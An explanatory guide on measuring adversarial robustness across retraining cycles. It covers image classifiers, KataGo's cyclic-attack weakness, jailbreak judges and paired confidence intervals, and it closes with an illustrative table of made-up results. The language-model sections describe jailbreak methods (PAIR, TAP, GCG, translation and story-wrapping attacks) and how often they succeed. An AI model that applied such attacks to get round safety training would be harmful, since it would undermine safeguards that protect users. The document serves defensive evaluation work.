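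Croce and Hein ran the full AutoAttack suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds every weakness.

Hidden gradients can also come from a step before the network. If a defence rounds each pixel to one of eight brightness levels, a tiny change usually has no effect and the gradient is again zero. An adapted attacker can compute gradients as if the rounding were absent, then test the result on the full system. One warning sign of hidden gradients is that Square Attack fools the model on images that both versions of APGD left correctly classified.

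*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images for each model and cites a 2019 checklist that calls for attacks to be adaptive, diverse and converged. AutoAttack helps with diversity and convergence, but it can't adapt to a particular defence because its settings are fixed. As *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes, the RobustBench leaderboard therefore lists each model's AutoAttack accuracy beside its best known accuracy, which may come from another attack. The two figures can differ by a few points, as they did for MeanSparse.

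### Adapting the attack to the new model

Some attackers are themselves trained models, and settings that work well against one defence may fail against another. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), researchers trained six defences for reinforcement-learning agents and tested each against 432 attackers that differed only in their settings. The strongest 5% of attackers, about 22 for each defence, overlapped little between defences. Two successive cycles of one model are probably more alike than six separate defences, so settings may carry over better between cycles. A team can check this by repeating the settings search after one cycle and comparing the result with the old settings.

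For language models, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports results on a fixed set of adversarial prompts separately from attacks run directly on each model. PAIR and TAP write readable prompts and revise them after seeing the responses, while GCG searches for strings of tokens. The table gives attack success rates for the direct attacks:

| Model | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
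| Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam, an earlier self-play method | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame, the paper's method | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

The earlier method looks slightly better than AdvGame when tested with GCG alone, but PAIR's attack success rate against it is five times as high as against AdvGame. A single adapted attack is therefore not enough to rank two cycles.

### Nine iterations of retraining in Go

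*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports one of the longest published tests of repeated retraining. The researchers used KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. They measure the amount of search in visits per move, and for one recent network they put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

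Earlier researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, although amateurs can beat the adversary. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then captures the whole ring. A person can stop this "cyclic" attack by capturing the inner group first.

Starting from that adversary and the KataGo network it had beaten, Tseng and colleagues repeated these steps nine times:

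1. Train the victim, the network under attack, on a mixture of games. In 82% of them it plays itself, and in 18% it plays a frozen copy of the latest adversary.
2. Stop when its win rate against that adversary levels off. Choose a checkpoint with a high win rate whose neighbouring checkpoints also do well.
3. Freeze the new victim and train the adversary further against it, usually starting with little search for the victim and adding more as the adversary wins.

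The victim learns only from its own moves in games against the adversary, so each of these games produces half as much training data as a self-play game. They make up 18% of games and therefore supply about 10% of the data. In trial runs, shares of at least 20% often weakened the victim's general play, while shares of 5% or less slowed its progress against the adversary.

Using 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained on. It also beat the earlier adversaries. The training data included games from every previous iteration, so the victims had a stored pool, although the researchers hadn't planned one.

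The final victim still lost to attackers it had not trained on. One was the ninth adversary, which the researchers trained after the last round of defence. Two others, named "atari" and "stall" after their playing styles, started from earlier attackers and trained without access to the intermediate victims.

| Opponent | Final victim's visits | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
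|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Atari | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Atari | 4,096 | 4% | Under 5% |
| Stall | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stall | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| Original KataGo network | 4,096 | 66% | 77% |

Retraining gave some protection, since the two new adversaries almost never won against a victim that searched deeply. But the ninth adversary won 42% of games even when the victim used 65,536 visits, although it had trained against at most 512. The victim had also become weaker at ordinary Go, which win rates against adversaries could not show. It lost 66% of games to the network it started from.

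A team judging by the middle iterations could have stopped too soon. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did badly against their victims at 16 or more visits, which looked like a successful defence. The ninth adversary beat all of those victims, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had become stuck during training. The original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved. A failed attack run is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker has had enough training and several different starting points.

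Every adversary in the nine iterations used some version of the cyclic attack. The versions differed in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the inner group. These differences hardly matter to a person, but the victims learned to resist particular versions without learning the general defence.

Other attempts to fix the weakness have had similar results. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to the program's regular training. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and another that used a different strategy to win 91% at 512 visits. After the developer added positions from both, they won 3% and 0% of games against the May 2024 network. A new adversary beat that network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

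Changing the architecture did not solve the problem either. A transformer network lost 78% of games to a cyclic adversary at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also describe ResTNet, a 2024 hybrid of a transformer and KataGo's type of network. It was more robust than a conventional network of similar size but still vulnerable to known cyclic positions. The study did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024.

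### Inputs that become easier to attack

Average robustness can rise while some inputs become less robust. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured this without relying on an attack's success. They used a program that can prove no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input, and searched for the smallest distance at which one does. This takes so much computation that they had to use a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units.

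"Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples" used a verification program to search for the nearest adversarial example for each of the nine wrong digits on ten images. The program finished for both the original and the adversarially trained network in 35 of the 90 cases. Across those 35, the average distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165 of the brightness range, but in seven the nearest adversarial example moved closer, by 12.8% on average. Each case pairs an image with one wrong digit, so an image could become easier to turn into a 3 while its nearest adversarial example of any kind moved further away. The sample is also small. But a better attack can't explain the seven decreases, because the program proved the distances instead of estimating them with an attack.

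Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues measured losses on larger networks in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. They count a robustness negative flip when an attack on an input fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one, searching for a new perturbation against each model. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, replacing a published network with a more robust one caused such flips on roughly 2% to 6% of images.

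In one case, replacing a network with another reduced robust error from 41.55% to 40.65%. The new network lost robustness on 6.3% of images and gained it on about 7.2%. Out of 2,000 images, that is 126 losses and about 144 gains, a net improvement of only 18. The two networks had different designs and training methods, so two cycles of the same network may differ less. Some of these losses and gains can also be noise, because an attack may miss an adversarial example in one run and find it in the next. A team can estimate this noise by attacking the same model twice with different random seeds.

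Robustness-congruent training tries to prevent these losses. It starts from the improved model and trains it on attacked inputs with the loss

$$\gamma\,L+\alpha\,D_{\text{new}}+\beta\,c\,D_{\text{old}},\qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma=1$$

where L is the ordinary loss on the attacked input. D_new and D_old measure how far the logits have moved from those of the improved model and the old model. The switch c is 1 if the old model classifies that attacked input correctly and 0 otherwise. In this way the model stays close to the old one where the old one was right.

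The method's gains were small. Across ten CIFAR-10 updates, it reduced robustness losses by 0.18 percentage points on average but raised robust error by 0.29, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for each measured loss rate. On four ImageNet updates, it reduced robustness losses by 0.66 points and robust error by 1.61, though some of this improvement may come from the extra adversarial training. An older method that protects only answers on clean inputs raised robust error from 40.65% to 84.05% in one update.

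A simpler safeguard is to list every input that lost robustness after a cycle and look for patterns. If most of these inputs belong to one class or one type of request, the team can add them to the next cycle.

### Errors by the judge

For language models, a measured change may come from the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared three judges, using eight attacks on three models with 50 harmful requests. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, a trained classifier gives a risk score, and the language model Qwen3 follows written instructions about refusal, detail and credibility.

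Attacks that translate the request into a less common language had success rates of 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%. They ranked first under keyword matching and last under Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but gives the attacker nothing useful.

The number of attempts also changed which attack ranked higher. On one model, an attack that rewrites requests succeeded 64% of the time with five separate searches, while an attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story succeeded 32% of the time with one attempt. When the rewriting attack had one search and the story attack had five attempts, the rates were 16% and 66%.

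Even unaltered requests can succeed after enough repetitions. In the main test, Llama 2's responses to the 50 original requests all counted as failures under every judge. When Nguyen and colleagues asked for 100 responses to each request, at least one counted as a success for 100% of requests under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3. An informal reading by hand gave an estimate of about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the Qwen3 judge or test for statistical significance, so the exact rates are less reliable than the large differences between judges.

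Repeated attempts also increase the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, independently each time, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on 87% of requests after giving 100 responses to each.

A judge's error rate can also change between cycles, because retraining changes how a model writes. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones. If the true attack success rate falls from 30% to 10%, the measured rate falls from 34% to 18%. But if the retrained model's unusual refusals make the judge flag 25% of harmless responses, the measured rate falls only to 31.5%, which hides most of the improvement. A team should save all responses, have people label a sample from every cycle, and rescore the old responses whenever it changes the judge.

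### Whether 52% is better than 50%

Suppose robust accuracy on the same 1,000 test images rises from 50% to 52% after a retraining cycle. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from −2.4 to 6.4 points, which includes both a clear loss and a large gain.

Because both models faced the same images, the team can make a more precise paired comparison. Images that both models got right, or both got wrong, contribute nothing to the change. If the new model gains g images and loses l out of n, the change is (g − l)/n and its standard error is

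$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g+l-\frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}$$

The same two-point rise can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many images changed:

| Images gained | Images lost | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 2 points | 0.8 to 3.2 points |
| 80 | 60 | 2 points | −0.3 to 4.3 points |
| 170 | 150 | 2 points | −1.5 to 5.5 points |

The largest losses in Angioni and colleagues' results, about 6% of images, are close to the middle row. With that much change, the team would need about 2,700 images for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gain. It has to save the result for every image because it can't calculate the smaller interval from the two averages alone.

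The paired interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test images. Retraining with another random seed might produce a model one point better or worse. If a decision depends on a small gain, the team should repeat the cycle with two or three seeds.

Using one test set to pick the best model from many cycles also tends to overstate that model's robustness. If ten cycles produce equally robust models, and the results for any two differ on about 140 of the 1,000 images, the best one will score about 1.3 points above the group's average by luck alone. The team should therefore set aside a second test set while it chooses a model, and use it once at the end.

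### Choosing the next step

The team should write down its limits before it sees the results. For example, it could require a gain of at least one point per cycle and allow clean accuracy to fall by no more than one point in total.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Robust accuracy rises under held-out and adapted attacks, and the other tests stay within their limits | Continue with the same settings |
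| The training attack rarely succeeds, but a held-out or adapted attack often does | Change the training attack |
| Robust accuracy is still rising at the current budget | Hold the budget for another cycle |
| Clean accuracy, an earlier attack or an important group of inputs falls below its limit | Roll back to the previous model |
| Several cycles bring less than the required gain, even after a change of attack | Stop |

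If several rows apply, rolling back comes first, because otherwise the next cycle would start from a damaged model. After checking the labels on the failed cycle's examples, the team can try them again with a smaller share or a lower learning rate.

The following made-up results include the rise from 50% to 52%, with 80 images gained and 60 lost:

| Test | Cycle 5 | Cycle 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84% | 83.5% |
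| Ten-step PGD, the training attack | 55% | 59% |
| PGD with 100 steps and five restarts | 51% | 53.5% |
| AutoAttack | 50% | 52% |
| Earlier attack that shifts pixels | 41% | 40.5% |
| Adapted attack | 47% | 47% |

The new model gains four points under the training attack but none under the adapted attack. Another cycle with the same PGD settings would probably widen that gap. There is no reason to roll back, so the team should keep the new model and use the adapted attack to make the next set of training examples. The team will then need a new attack for independent testing.

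The team can't yet conclude that retraining has stopped helping. Its interval for the AutoAttack gain runs from −0.3 to 4.3 points, so the true gain could be well above the one-point minimum. The team should stop for lack of progress only if the upper end of the interval is below one point. With 10,000 images and the same rate of change, the interval would extend about 0.7 points either side of the measured gain, so a measured gain of 0.2 points would justify stopping.

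If an attack fails on all 200 test inputs, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. Before using this result to justify stopping retraining, the team should rerun the attack with more steps, a new starting point and a different loss or strategy. If the attack still fails, the team can run the sealed test on the chosen model and report that result with the attack's budget and settings.
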